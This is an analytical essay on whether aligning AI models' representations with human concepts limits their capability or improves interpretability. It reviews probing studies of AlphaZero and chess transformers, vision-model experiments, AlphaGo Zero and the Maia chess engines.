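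The gentler version of the fit, which protects each picture's neighbourhood, gives a rough idea of where a concept that people lack might remain in a model. Muttenthaler and colleagues looked separately at the ten directions along which a model's representations of pictures varied most and at the other 758. In the top ten, the gentler version looked more like the naive human fit than like the original model, but in the rest it looked more like the original. It had reorganised the broad categories along human lines and left the finer detail largely as the model learned it. Most of that detail is surely ordinary, such as differences between breeds of dog. But if the model also had a concept that people lack, this method would probably have left it intact and no easier to read, in which case alignment would limit interpretability but not capability.

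Fine-tuning is an intermediate case. It changes the network's own weights, so in general nobody can recompute the old representation from the new one, and no formula guarantees what survives. Whether an M−H concept survives depends on the mix of training objectives. If the concept never affects which two pictures people find most alike, training on human judgments creates no pressure to keep or remove it. The penalty on moving the weights creates weak pressure to keep it, and continued training on the original task would create strong pressure. A concept that survived because of the original task would be useful and would lie outside the part of the representation that human judgments had shaped. Only measurement can show which limit applies to a particular fine-tuned model.

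### Cheung's case for "beneficial misalignment"

Cheung (2026) states the capability limit most boldly in *Beneficial Misalignment*, an essay published that March on the blog of MIT's Poggio Lab. The essay criticizes NeuroAI, the field that draws on brain science to build AI and often measures progress by how closely a network's activity matches a brain's. Cheung sees the appeal of this approach, since the brain is our only proof that general intelligence is possible, but thinks it assumes without examination that the brain is also the upper limit of intelligence.

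Cheung pictures human intelligence as a point, or at best a small region, in a space of possible abilities. Below the human level, resemblance to people is a reasonable sign of competence, since a robot that walks like a person is probably walking well. Above that level, Cheung argues, resemblance becomes a constraint, and forcing a system to process information exactly as people do will "implicitly cap its potential at the human level". The essay's main example is AlphaGo's move 37. The essay recommends judging systems by whether they achieve the things we want, such as cures and discoveries, rather than by whether they think like us.

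This argument depends heavily on the word "exactly." A system that matched people in every respect, including speed and memory, could not do better than they do, almost by definition. None of the methods for raising alignment requires such a close match, and a machine that uses human concepts can still win by calculating more, as Deep Blue did. Move 37 doesn't establish a limit either, since a program with a thoroughly human representation and a deeper search might choose it too.

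Cheung's claim about representations is more cautious than the claim about the cap. Cheung says only that superintelligence "might" require representations that look nothing like ours. That seems possible, and it is a reason not to judge progress by resemblance to the brain. But we can't infer from it how much a given degree of alignment would limit a given model.

Cheung also allows that a network mirroring the brain may be scientifically valuable to people trying to understand the brain, even if it isn't the most capable network. He asks that the goals of explanation and capability not "constrain one another". That works when the goals belong to different projects, with one network for the neuroscientist and another for the engineer. But a hospital that wants a model to diagnose better than its doctors, and wants the doctors to be able to check its reasons, has both goals for the same network.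 The hospital could learn from outcomes how often the model had been right, but not whether its reasons were good in the current patient's case.

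## Whether stronger models move away from human concepts

The argument for a limit starts from the claim that a model can beat people by using concepts they don't have. That would seldom happen if models mostly kept to human concepts as they got stronger, and making them more human-like would lose little. But if they moved away from human concepts, the limit would become more severe with each generation.

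### Olah's curve

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger described the views of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. The post includes a graph in which models become harder to understand as they get stronger, then easier, then harder again.

The simplest models, such as linear regressions, are easy to understand because anyone can read their coefficients. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand. Olah thinks this is because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that only roughly match them. With more capacity, the concepts become crisper. Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to understand than the older, weaker AlexNet. He expected models to become harder to understand again around human-level performance, as they moved on to concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien".

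Olah thought people might still be able to learn the alien concepts. A commenter on Hubinger's post asked where AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, would sit on the graph. Olah called any answer "wild speculation", but guessed that the program had concepts Go players lacked and hoped that people could learn them with effort. On the downward slope, he expected concepts to take more and more effort to learn but remain very useful to anyone who learned them. Hubinger thought the final fall might disappear if AI systems helped people interpret the models.

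The graph is better known than its evidence warrants. In a reply to the forum post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Olah explained that he had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition and that "people shouldn't take this graph too seriously". He based it on informal impressions of a handful of image models. A network with no hidden layer that recognised handwritten digits was easy to understand, one with a single hidden layer was very hard, larger ones were perhaps slightly easier, and AlexNet and then InceptionV1 were easier still. Olah also listed other possible causes of this pattern, including networks that had memorised their training pictures, networks that packed several features into each neuron, and peculiarities of vision models. His impressions cover the dip and the rise in the graph. The final fall, which bears on superhuman concepts, was a guess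 about models he had not studied.

Later researchers also doubted the dip. According to the same forum post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda thought the graph was wrong for language models, because tiny ones had turned out to be fairly easy to understand. One commenter tried to reconcile the two views by suggesting that a tiny language model may be readable mainly because it does so little. As models grow, people could explain more of their abilities in total but a smaller share of them. Similarly, a stronger model might share more concepts with people than a weaker one does and also have more concepts that people lack.

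Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post a year later, questioned the rise in interpretability. He wrote that image classifiers seem to use concepts close to human ones, but that researchers had little idea how the networks built them, and that the images that most strongly activate a single neuron can be unrecognizable. A model's concepts may be hard to find even if they are easy to understand. People understand their own concepts, but neuroscientists still can't identify them from the brain's wiring.

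### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expects most useful concepts to be the same for any capable mind, a view called the natural abstraction hypothesis. In a set of slides, Wentworth describes abstraction as summarising the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant "far away". To predict whether a tree will shade a house this afternoon, for example, you need its height, width and position, but not the arrangement of its leaves. Such summaries are usually tiny compared with what they summarise. Since the world largely determines which summaries are useful, a machine that predicts the world well should arrive at much the same ones as people.

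In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky to the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it fails badly, Wentworth thinks interpretability will only ever find weak correlations that break down in new situations. If it holds, most human concepts can be translated faithfully and reasonably briefly into the concepts of a strong AI. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view that it fails a probability of about 10–20%.

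Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is less absolute than that contrast suggests. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in a machine. He expects less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, and the least in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. His example is "easy to understand", which is not a property of the environment. A machine with no counterpart to mental effort might sort problems by which of seven methods solves them, and have no category that matches ours.

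The hypothesis is compatible with superhuman concepts. It predicts that nearly everything in H will also be somewhere in M, which would leave H−M almost empty, but it implies much less about M−H. A machine could have our concepts of trees and electrons and also have a good summary, not yet noticed by anyone, of some part of the world. Physicists have repeatedly found useful summaries, such as entropy, that people had lacked for most of history. If Wentworth is right, researchers should be able to find human concepts in a strong model, but the model may also contain others.

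### Whether models converge on each other

Some measurements support the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks' representations grow more alike as the networks improve, even when one network learned from pictures and another from text. Huh and colleagues suggested that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of the world. They tested the hypothesis by measuring whether different models place the same items close together, according to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025).

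Neighbour overlap is one way to measure how similarly two models arrange the same items. With a thousand captioned photographs, you take one photograph and list the ten others that a vision model places nearest to it. You then list the ten captions that a language model places nearest to that photograph's caption. If three items are on both lists, the overlap is 0.3. The score for that pair of models is the average overlap across all thousand items. Other measures compare the whole arrangement, including how far apart distant items are.

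Larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the best match, so models with more layers get more chances at a high score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for this by shuffling the data, so that photographs no longer went with their own captions, and measuring how high the scores went by chance. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards greater similarity in the overall arrangement largely disappeared after the correction, but the trend in neighbour overlap remained. As models got larger, their representations increasingly had the same items as neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours did not become more similar.

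The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that correcting for taking the best score over many layers can by itself remove the trend in overall similarity, so they consider convergence at that scale an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent agreement may come from spurious correlations, which larger models have more room to pick up. Agreement on neighbours seems well established, but any stronger claim is unsettled.

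Even complete convergence between models would not show that they converge on human concepts. Two vision models could become more similar by learning the same useful pattern that no person has noticed. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* points out that better models should come to resemble brains only if brains share the representation that the models are approaching. In the odd-one-out tests on THINGS, model size had little effect on agreement with people. Models may therefore be converging on each other faster than on people.

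Hewitt and colleagues reject the idea that scale will close the gap between people and machines. They allow that the gap could seem to narrow as machines approach human performance, but expect it to widen once machines surpass it, because "we do not yet know how to do what we can't". They also point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's answer, for reasons nobody understands. This sensitivity is a real puzzle, but it looks more like a defect than like knowledge. Superhuman performance also doesn't necessarily require new concepts, since Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by combining fast search with chess knowledge that people had programmed into it.

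### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Chess offers a better test than photographs, because machines play it far better than people do and people have named and defined many chess concepts. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for those concepts in a network trained without human games. AlphaZero starts with random moves and learns by playing itself, so any human concept it contains must be useful for winning.

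The researchers, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, recorded the network's activations for the positions in 100,000 human games. They trained probes to predict two groups of concepts from these activations. One group came from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine whose hand-written rules score things like king safety and threats. The other was a list of 116 concepts they programmed themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They repeated this at all 20 layers and for copies of the network saved throughout training. The probes were sparse, meaning a penalty pushed each one to use as few activations as possible.

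AlphaZero's network represented many human chess concepts. In the longer 2021 version of the paper, a probe on the middle layers of a well-trained network predicts Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with a score above 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Probes on the raw board or on an untrained network did much worse for most concepts, so the trained network must have been computing them. The researchers also fitted a simple formula that predicted AlphaZero's own evaluation from the pieces left on the board. After 128,000 of the million training steps, the formula's weights for a knight, a rook and a queen had settled near the values that beginners learn.

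Before seeing the other results, Kramnik compared games between copies of AlphaZero's network from different stages of training, and he could describe each improvement in ordinary chess terms. The network first learned what the pieces were worth, then how to judge king safety, then which attacks would succeed. At least up to that stage, AlphaZero became stronger by getting better at things chess players already understood.

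Other results point the other way. As AlphaZero got stronger, its representation of threats became more similar to Stockfish's, then less similar. The same happened in the late layers with Stockfish's score for material, the value of the pieces on the board. This is the closest this literature comes to directly observing the final fall on Olah's curve, since it follows one system as it grows stronger. But the probes could still predict specific threats very well, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. AlphaZero may have the usual concept of a threat but weight individual threats differently than Stockfish does.

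Most concepts also became readable in the first half of the network, and later layers did not make them easier to read. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later layers are either choosing a move or computing something not on their list of concepts. They also used a method that breaks activations into recurring patterns without being given any concepts, and most of the patterns it found in the later layers remain unexplained. If AlphaZero has superhuman concepts, the later layers are a natural place to look for them. Schut and colleagues then searched for such concepts directly, partly by comparing the network's activations on its own games and on human games.

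The study also found that human concepts emerged in much the same way when the researchers trained AlphaZero again from a different random start, but its opening preferences were less consistent. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two third moves that many players consider equally good. One run gave the Berlin defence a probability of 93%, while another gave it 5.5% and the alternative 89%. The game seems to determine which concepts a player learns more than how the player uses them.

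### Deep layers in a chess transformer

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) reached a much bleaker conclusion in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 270 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed it for six strategic ideas, using a suite of 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by idea. The six included control of the centre and knight outposts, which are squares where a knight is hard to drive away.

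Lomasov and colleagues tested how well probes could tell positions with a given concept from positions without it. At layers 2 and 5 of the model's 18 layers, the best probes were right about 80–85% of the time. At layer 15, the deepest layer tested, the figure was usually between 50% and 65%. Guessing gives 50%, so some concepts were barely detectable there. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable.

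Their experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because they tested only one model. Its 18 layers choose a move together, so layer 15 is a later stage of the calculation than layer 2, not a stronger player. Showing that strength drives models away from human concepts would require comparing weaker and stronger models, as McGrath and colleagues did with copies of AlphaZero. The single-model study also reports no probe trained on the raw board. The centre pawns are visible in the input, so some of the success in the early layers may reflect how little the model had processed the position by then.

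AlphaZero showed a similar pattern. For threats and a few other concepts, probes did best in an early layer and much worse in later ones. McGrath and colleagues thought the network was probably using these concepts as intermediate steps and then discarding them, or storing them in a form their probes couldn't read. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks these concepts.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the model on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting places of the pieces behind the pawns, so that memorised openings are useless. They built a set of 240 Chess960 positions and had strong players label them. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions, which the researchers take as a sign that the model had memorised patterns without a general grasp of the concepts. They give the drop as 10–20% in the abstract, but in their table it ranges from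 about 1 to 12 percentage points. The model also plays Chess960 badly, closer to amateur level. A model that fails to recognise a knight outpost in an unfamiliar position has too weak a grasp of a human concept, which is different from having a better concept of its own.

### What a failed probe shows

When a probe fails to find a concept, the concept may be missing from the network, or it might be readable with a different type of classifier, more training examples, or a probe at another place in the network.

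The probe may be too restricted to find a concept that the network represents. McGrath and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 64 activations, one per square, mark the square of a queen that the opponent can capture. Together the activations contain all the information, but a sparse probe, limited to a few of them, would use only those for the squares where queens are most often captured and miss queens on other squares.

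The transformer turns a chess position and a candidate move into 79 symbols and has a separate list of activations for each. The two simpler probes that Lomasov and colleagues used read only the list from which the model estimates how likely it is to play the move. Information about the rest of the board may well have been in the other lists, so these probes could have missed it.

A third probe did read all 79 lists. It could ignore 78 of them and copy the simpler logistic probe, so with enough data it should do at least as well. It did worse for every concept in every reported test. On knight outposts in ordinary chess, for example, it scored 62% and the logistic probe scored 80%. The simpler probe found the information, so the larger one must have failed to learn it from a small set of examples. A low score from any of the three probes could have the same cause.

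The network's version of a concept may also differ from the researcher's definition. A concept such as "threats" combines a list of facts with a judgment about how serious they are. If the network encodes the same facts but a different judgment, the probe's score falls, even though a person could understand the difference.

A successful probe can also mislead. Stockfish has an imbalance score, which compares the two sides' mixtures of pieces. A probe could read this score from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one, and the score contributed almost nothing to predicting AlphaZero's own evaluations, so the network may barely have used it.

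Even if a failed probe did prove that a network lacks a human concept, that concept would belong to H−M, the set that only people have. The argument for a limit depends on concepts in M−H, which only the network has, and a network can lack one of our concepts without having a better one. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence for a superhuman concept, and a successful probe can't find one because it detects a concept people already have.

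### Six vision models

Colin and colleagues avoid this difficulty by starting from the model's own image features and asking whether people can make sense of them. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) had already done this with nine vision models and concluded that more capable ones were not necessarily easier to interpret. Their participants saw examples of pictures that activated a feature strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new pictures activated it. Colin and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models, replacing the strongly activating examples with uninformative pictures. People were still right 60% of the time for one model and 54% for the other, evidently because they could rule out the wrong picture. The two models swapped places in the ranking when their scores were measured against these baselines.

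Colin and colleagues therefore stopped asking people to choose between two pictures. Instead, they asked some people to click where a feature would appear in a new picture and others to describe the feature in words. They scored how well each description fitted the pictures and how closely different people's descriptions agreed. They analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants. All six models were vision transformers. Two were supervised, meaning they had learned from pictures with human category labels. The other four were foundation models, which learn from much larger collections without such labels and serve as a starting point for many tasks.

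| Model | Type | Clicking score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | supervised | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | foundation | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | foundation | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | foundation | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | foundation | 71.0 | 0.433 |

All four foundation models were harder to interpret than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. People's confidence in their descriptions of features did not reflect this. They were most confident about features from DINOv2, which came last on both measures in the table.

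The study by Colin and colleagues doesn't establish that more capable models are less readable. They compared three measures of readability with performance on three tasks: classifying pictures, dividing a scene into its parts, and grouping the pieces of one object. None of the nine correlations was significant, and they conclude that capability and interpretability are unrelated.

Six models are too few to establish that. With so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.81 in either direction before the usual test counts it as significant. All six correlations for classification and scene division were negative, the direction a trade-off would produce, but they ranged from −0.48 to −0.77, so even the strongest just missed the threshold. The correlation of 0.84 between the clicking score and human-like similarity judgments on THINGS only just passed it. Adding one more model could change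 which of these correlations are significant. Colin and colleagues report 27 such correlations, and with that many tests, one or two can reach significance by chance.

Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models match or exceed human performance partly by developing "superhuman" features, which are effective for the task but hard for people to understand. This seems inconsistent with their claim that readability and performance are unrelated. If unreadable features made models better, the better models should be less readable. Six models may be too few to reveal that relationship, but in that case the data don't particularly support the superhuman explanation either. DINOv3 also counts against that explanation, since it is one of the most capable models in the set and close to the most readable of the foundation models.

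The gap has simpler explanations. The supervised models learned from categories that people had chosen, so it isn't surprising that people recognise their features. The strongest predictor of readability was how concentrated a feature is within the picture, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. If a feature responds to a beak, people can point to it, which they can't do if it responds to a whole scene being underwater, even though "underwater" is as familiar a concept as "beak". Concentrated features and human-like similarity judgments may also go together in these six models, as Colin and colleagues acknowledge, so the study can't show which of them makes a model readable.

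Some of the difficulty may also come from the sparse autoencoders that extracted the features. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on each model, it recovered about 84% of DINOv2's features but only about half of those from CLIP and DINOv3. Excluding the features that did not reappear barely changed the scores. Even so, a feature found by only one autoencoder is a doubtful candidate for a concept that the model itself relies on.

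The participants were also members of the public who spent 10 to 13 minutes on the task. A birdwatcher might recognise a feature that they could not, and a feature they couldn't identify from nine example pictures may simply be one that people haven't discovered yet. The comparison can't separate the effect of a model's strength from that of its training, because the six models differ in both. A cleaner test would move one model's representation, such as DINOv2's, towards human similarity judgments and measure what the model gains and loses.

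## What it costs to impose human structure

*Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) compares DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on human similarity judgments. People found the fine-tuned version much easier to interpret, but it was worse at classifying images.

### DINOv2 before and after

The judgments came from NIGHTS, a collection of about 20,000 sets of three computer-generated pictures. Each set has a reference picture and two variations on it, and people chose the variation that looked more like the reference. The collection includes only sets on which six to ten people all made the same choice. The pictures in a set usually show similar subjects and differ in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects.

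Each training set has a reference picture and two variations. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights until the variation people chose is closer to the reference than the other one by a fixed margin. Once a set meets the margin, it has no further effect. The model learns which pictures look alike to people without learning any new names.

Colin and colleagues measured readability with the same clicking test they used to compare six vision models. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each model and picked 559 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories. For each photograph, they took the three features that contributed most to the model's answer, which gave 1,677 trials per model. A click scores 50 on an average spot and 100 where the feature is strongest. The analysis covers answers from 119 people and includes DINOv3, a newer model from the same family.

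| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with people on NIGHTS | Clicking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.0% | 86.8 | 71.2 |
| DINOv3 | 83.9% | 87.8 | 78.1 |
| DINOv2, human-aligned | 77.0% | 95.5 | 86.8 |

The human-aligned version scored significantly higher on the clicking test than DINOv2 or DINOv3, but it made 23 mistakes per hundred pictures, compared with 16 for DINOv2. DINOv3 matched DINOv2's accuracy and scored about seven points higher on the clicking test, though that difference was not statistically significant. If the gain is real, DINOv3 achieved it without human similarity judgments, perhaps because its training encourages features that stay within one part of a picture.

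Colin and colleagues measured accuracy by training a linear classifier on top of each model, leaving the model unchanged. The figures therefore measure how easily a linear classifier can distinguish ImageNet's categories using the model's representations. Some of the seven-point gap may reflect knowledge that the human-aligned version still has in a form that is harder for such a classifier to use.

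After looking through examples, Colin and colleagues judged that alignment also made the features cover smaller areas, depend less on the rest of the scene and become visually poorer. They suggest that this loss of context explains the fall in accuracy. That is plausible, since the surroundings in a photograph often help to identify its subject, but they did not test it.

The change in the features also makes the gain in readability harder to interpret. People can more easily click on a feature with a definite place in the picture, whether or not they have a concept for it. In the six-model study, people also described concentrated features better, so clicking scores probably don't depend on small size alone. But Colin and colleagues did not ask anyone to describe the features of the aligned DINOv2.

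Their later work makes the result harder to explain. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) again found that a model's readability goes with its agreement with people on broad categories, not on fine distinctions, where agreement was high in all the models they tested. NIGHTS tests fine distinctions, so fine-tuning on it seems an unlikely way to make a model readable.

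One possible reason is that ordinary models differ too little on NIGHTS for a correlation to appear. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are only a point apart, while the fine-tuned, aligned version scores well above both. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have made the features more local for reasons unrelated to human judgment, and the locality helped. A useful control would be to fine-tune DINOv2 on the same pictures with answers that did not come from people, then repeat the clicking test. Without this control, the experiment shows that this fine-tuning made the model easier to read, but not that human similarity was the cause.

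### Which judgments, and how many

The fall in accuracy was no surprise. Sundaram and colleagues (2024) had already fine-tuned several vision models on NIGHTS, compared each human-aligned model with its original on a range of tasks, and found both gains and losses.

| Task | Comparisons in which the aligned model did better |
|---|---|
| Counting objects | 35 of 36 |
| Estimating depth | 27 of 36 |
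| Dividing a scene into parts | 16 of 20 |

The aligned models were also better at retrieval, such as finding a shop's photograph of a garment from a customer's snapshot of it. They were mostly worse on standard tests of classifying natural images. The differences were mostly small on specialised pictures, such as those from satellites and microscopes, with the aligned models sometimes better and sometimes worse.

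The pattern makes sense given what NIGHTS contains. People who compare two pictures of the same subject notice pose, colour and number, so a model that learns from them should get better at counting. But two dogs of different breeds in the same pose look alike to most people, and training that moves their representations closer together makes it harder for a classifier to tell the breeds apart.

Sundaram and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with the same number of triplets from other sources. Models trained on the odd-one-out answers in THINGS got worse at counting and retrieval. Triplets that differed only in low-level distortions, such as colour shifts, made little difference, and neither did triplets made from ImageNet's categories. On the garment task, performance rose over roughly the first thousand training steps and then declined, but it stayed above that of the original model.

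It would be misleading to give a single figure for the performance lost by imposing human structure, because the same models gained or lost depending on the task, the kind of judgment and the length of training. DINOv2's seven-point loss came from one choice of judgments and one method.

### Moving the groups and keeping the neighbours

Muttenthaler and colleagues designed their two methods to avoid such losses. With both, they aimed to change global structure (how broad groups such as animals and vehicles lie relative to each other) while preserving local structure (which pictures are each other's nearest neighbours).

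In the 2023 method, Muttenthaler and colleagues convert each picture's similarities to all the others into shares that add up to one. They divide each similarity by a small number, called the temperature, and take the exponential, so the most similar pictures get nearly all of the total. The training objective penalises the new representation when its shares differ from those of the original representation.

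Suppose a photograph of a tabby has a similarity of 0.9 to another cat, 0.8 to a lynx and 0.2 to a truck (the numbers are invented). With a temperature of 0.1, the shares are

cat 0.731, lynx 0.269, truck 0.0007

Pushing the truck away during training, from a similarity of 0.2 to −0.3, raises the penalty by about 0.003, while pushing the other cat away by much less, from 0.9 to 0.7, raises it by about 0.46. Human judgments can therefore move the truck almost freely, but the cat and the lynx stay roughly where they were. Another term discourages the transformation from doing more than rescaling the whole space.

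With the protection in place, 76% of test images kept the same nearest neighbour, compared with 12% under the naive fit. The protection caused almost no loss in human-likeness. For one version of CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and their captions, agreement with people on THINGS rose from 47% to about 60% under either method. The two methods had very different effects on learning from few examples. The table below shows averages over six tests in which a classifier saw five examples per category.

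| Model | Original | Naive fit | With neighbours protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smallest version | 53.1% | 41.2% | 55.0% |
| CLIP, larger version | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| CLIP, larger version with more data | 71.1% | 50.7% | 72.3% |

The gains are modest, but the naive fit lowered performance by 12 to 20 points, so most of that loss came from the method and was avoidable. Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted the protected transformation to deliberately wrong answers, in which the odd one out was never the picture people had chosen. This either changed nothing or made the models substantially worse, which suggests that the gains depend on the content of the human judgments.

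The transformation made the larger CLIP models with the most training data slightly worse on the tests with the finest categories, such as kinds of texture, where human judgments about broad groups help little. Models trained only on ImageNet's labels gained little outside the broadest categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues conjecture that the transformation can only rearrange concepts a model already has, and that these models may lack the ones people use.

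AligNet, the later method, changes the weights themselves and protects local structure by penalizing weights that move far from their starting values. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the resulting models by giving a classifier a single example of each category. The aligned model did better in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of pet photographs, alignment made DINOv2 2.7 times as accurate. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong and people don't, the aligned models improved by up to 9.5 percentage points.

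An ordinary model, for example, placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After alignment, lizards were near other animals, so a classifier that had seen one lizard as its example of "animal" had a better chance of recognising a dog. Models with different training objectives also arranged pictures quite differently before alignment and much more similarly after it. Alignment evidently replaced much of each model's own broad organisation, and losing that organisation did not hurt performance on these tests.

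Muttenthaler and colleagues note that perfect alignment with human judgment may not be desirable in a technical system, because human judgment contains flaws and contradictions.

Neither Muttenthaler study measured whether people could interpret the aligned models. Colin and colleagues point out that this line of work has treated better prediction of human judgments as a proxy for interpretability. So nobody tested interpretability in the models used as evidence that alignment can preserve accuracy, and the evidence that alignment improves interpretability comes from a model that lost accuracy. Running the clicking test on AligNet's models would be an easy way to find out whether a model can be both accurate and interpretable.

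### What ImageNet accuracy leaves out

These results provide little evidence about superhuman concepts, because an answer on ImageNet is correct when it matches the category a person gave the photograph. If DINOv2 had learned some regularity among birds that ornithologists had missed, its score would improve only where that regularity helped it predict the names people already use.

The seven-point drop therefore probably comes largely from losing distinctions that people make, such as those between dog breeds. If so, fine-tuning on what looks alike to people gave the model more of one part of H, human similarity judgments, but removed some of another, human knowledge of what things are. Some of the drop could also come from losing patterns like those behind adversarial examples.

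The gains have the same limitation. A model that sorts lizards with the other animals has become better at a human classification scheme, but we can't tell from this improvement whether any concept in M−H survived. The capability limit concerns information about the right answer, and people decided the right answer for this task.

Some of the tests that Sundaram and colleagues used have answers that don't depend on human categories, such as the distance to a wall or the number of apples on a table. The aligned models mostly improved on these tests. But people judge depth and count objects well, so the models had little superhuman ability to lose. Testing whether alignment removes such ability requires a task where the answer doesn't depend on human judgment and the model already outperforms people. In medicine, the model could predict which patients later fell ill instead of the grade a radiologist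 would have given. Games are simpler because the rules determine who has won.

### Go with and without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. The program starts with random moves and plays itself. Before each move, a search uses the network's guesses to explore possible continuations, and it usually finds a stronger move than the network's first guess. The network then learns to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. A better network makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

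To find out what human games contribute, they trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in a collection of amateur games. They measured how often each network's first choice matched the move played in professional games.

| Network | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% |
| Self-taught, smaller, 3 days | 49.0% |
| Self-taught, larger, 40 days | 51.3% |

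The human-trained network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours of starting from random play. After three days, the self-taught program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues had warned that human data might impose a "ceiling" on systems trained to copy experts, and the comparison supports that concern.

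The difference in prediction is smaller than the difference in strength might suggest. A Go board has 361 points, yet the self-taught network's first choice matched the professional's about half the time. The larger network, with more training, matched the professional's choice slightly more often than the smaller one. During training, the program rediscovered several standard corner sequences and later came to prefer variations that professionals hadn't known. Much of its strength seems to have developed alongside human concepts, and a modest share of different choices accompanied a huge advantage.

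The manuscript is also inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of professional games. The text says the human-trained network did, but the table lists a lower error for the smaller self-taught network, 0.177 against 0.207. The table fits better with the playing results. If the table is right, the self-taught network evaluated professionals' positions more accurately than the human-trained one, even though it was worse at predicting their next move.

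AlphaGo Master weakens the idea that training with human material limits a program to human level. Master used the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero, but it also learned from human games and had hand-designed inputs. It beat the strongest professionals 60–0 in online games, then lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. The human material may have made Master weaker than AlphaGo Zero, which trained without it, though the two differed in other ways too.

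Search also accounts for a large part of the programs' strength. Silver and colleagues rated them on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played its network's first choice. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739. So a constraint that made the network somewhat worse might not have made the whole program worse than people, because search might have made up part of the difference.

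### Chess engines that play like people

Chess has a more deliberate example of human imitation in Maia, a set of nine networks that predict a human player's next move (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, 2020). Each network learned from Lichess games between players in one rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), each band supplied about 12 million games. Maia's design is derived from AlphaZero but uses no search, because looking further ahead would find moves that the players missed.

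The obvious alternative, weakening a strong engine until it matches the player, made the engine easier to beat but no more human. McIlroy-Young and colleagues limited how far Stockfish could look ahead. Of the Stockfish versions, the strongest best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, even relatively weak ones, presumably because people try to find good moves and often succeed. Leela, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, predicted human moves better than the limited versions of Stockfish, but about equally well for players of all strengths. Each Maia network predicted moves best near the level it had trained on, and more accurately than either engine.

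Maia is far weaker than the superhuman Leela because it was trained to copy human moves. *Neural Networks for Chess* gives the version trained on 1100-rated players a Lichess rating of 1487 in fast games, slightly below the site's average of 1525. That version is still stronger than the players it copied, so imitation doesn't necessarily limit a system to the level of its examples. One likely reason is that it plays the move most players would choose, which avoids many of the blunders individual players make.

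Researchers have since used Maia mainly to model human players, and nobody has presented it as a rival to the strongest engines. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Leela is the superhuman engine and the weakest Maia represents a less skilled player. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces Maia's nine networks with one that covers all skill levels and was trained on 169 million games. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) still uses the original Maia as its baseline and claims a 25% improvement. The paper's main criticism is that Maia does not explicitly model the thought processes behind human decisions.

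### Copying moves and sharing concepts

That criticism explains why we can't use Maia or the human-trained Go network to estimate how much performance human-aligned representations would sacrifice. Both learned to produce human outputs. If players rated 1100 usually lose a knight in some position, Maia's training rewards it for losing the knight. That objective rules out superhuman play whatever concepts the network uses.

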